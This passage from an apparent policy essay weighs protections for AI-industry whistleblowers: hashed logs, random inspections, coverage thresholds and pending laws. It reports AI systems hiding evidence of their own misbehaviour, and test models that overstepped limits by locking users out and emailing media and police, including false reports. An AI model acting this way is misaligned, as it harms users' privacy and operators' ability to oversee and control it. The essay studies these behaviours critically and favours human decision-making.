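A developer could keep those records private and still prove later that it had not changed them. At the end of each day, a program would calculate a "hash" of the log, a short code that changes completely if someone alters even one character. The next day's log would include the previous code, so altering an old entry would change every later code. The company would send each day's code to the authority. The code would reveal nothing about the model, but an inspector who later obtained the log could recalculate the codes and compare them with those the authority had received to see whether anyone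 had rewritten the log.

The method cannot show that an entry was true when the company made it. The chief executive could also run the model on computers that kept no log. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the log with records that are hard to fake, such as electricity use or bills from a cloud provider.

Another problem is that AI agents might control the systems that keep the records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR argues that because AI systems have started to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, companies should protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. This would also make it harder for a manager to have an agent remove evidence from the logs.

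Good records would also let a reporter reveal less. One of the eight could write only that the authority should check the safeguard settings on the developer's most capable model. The inspector would find the details in the records, so the reporter could leave out any that might identify them.

The inspection could still reveal that somebody had talked, but random inspections would disguise this. Suppose inspectors visit a developer in one randomly chosen week in ten, an insider reports in 1% of weeks, and every report leads to a visit that week. The chance that any particular visit followed a report is then only 9%, compared with 100% if inspectors came only after reports. This would require about five inspections a year at each developer, which a regulator with three people who understand AI could not carry out.

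SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a model. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a federal law that would allow the Commerce Secretary to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and to send government auditors to test its products. The proposal would also block states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Amodei has called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder.

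Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on the most powerful models and finds some Republican support, but says their scope and timing are uncertain under divided government. A state could introduce inspections sooner.

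### Deciding which companies to cover

A threshold based on headcount would exempt a company because it had replaced its staff. The directive's 50-worker rule for internal channels has this flaw, and SB 53's revenue test misses a developer that sells little. S. 5601 uses spending instead. It would cover a company with at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts if the company, or the developer of the model it uses, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. This would include a well-funded developer with no commercial customers, but only if it did business with the military.

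Computing power is a more direct measure, since developers need a great deal of it whether they have eight employees or 8,000. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power every year, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as whether it can help an expert make a biological weapon, would avoid this problem. However, the developer usually does the testing and has a reason to find that its model falls just short, so an independent evaluator would have to repeat the tests.

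A sensible law could set several tests for expensive duties such as inspections and certification, and impose those duties on a company that met any of them. A ban on retaliation costs an honest company almost nothing, so it can apply to everyone, as it would under S. 1792. Legislators could also count the people with access to each powerful model and require more frequent inspections as that number fell. Unlike the directive's rule, this would give a developer more obligations when it had fewer witnesses.

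### Letting AI systems report

If AI systems do most of a developer's work, they may also see most of its misconduct. In tests, some models have already tried to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, describes tests in which the model had access to a command line and instructions to act boldly or take initiative. When it found serious wrongdoing, it frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing the media and law enforcement. Anthropic warned users to be careful with such instructions.

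How often models do this depends heavily on the situation. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) placed models from several developers in invented cases of misconduct. The rates varied widely between models, rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or the model had more obvious alternatives. Both sets of tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would report.

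The case for allowing AI models to report wrongdoing is strongest when there are few human witnesses. A model has no salary, shares or visa to lose. At the hypothetical developer, an AI agent that manages the computers might notice the missing safeguards even if the company had coached all eight people to lie.

False reports are a serious objection to letting AI models report misconduct. In October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with its Petri tool and found that some tried to report conduct that the test had made plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. If a model wrongly reported just one in 10,000 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags each week, the authorities would receive about ten false reports a week from one company. Someone could also plant false documents in a competitor's files to make its AI agents report it.

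People would also lose privacy if AI models could report wrongdoing on their own judgement. Customers give these models medical records, legal documents and business plans, and they might stop if a model could decide to send that material to the police. Teaching models to contact outsiders against their operator's wishes would also conflict with efforts to keep them under control, since developers would find it hard to train models to disobey their operator only for good reasons.

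Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. The document says that Claude reporting severe misconduct without authorisation might be right in principle. But for now it tells Claude to basically rule this out, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue.

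Above all, a model can't be a reliable check on the people who control it. The chief executive could retrain the model to ignore missing safeguards, block its messages or use a different model for the secret project. The automatic monitors that screen agents' actions could also stop a report before anyone outside the company received it.

A more modest arrangement would leave the decision to a human. A monitoring model could flag any change to the safeguards in the protected log and send the flag to the board and an outside evaluator. Nobody would have to let the model email the police. An inspector could later check whether the company had deleted a flag or altered the monitor.

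Employment law protects people against dismissal, lost pay and threats. It would not protect the model, and a company that retrained or deleted it would not have retaliated against anyone in the legal sense. Gitau and colleagues propose changing covered "individual" to covered "person", but even that would add organisations, not AI systems. The safety lead who took the model's flag to the Attorney General would have the same protection as if they had found the problem themselves.
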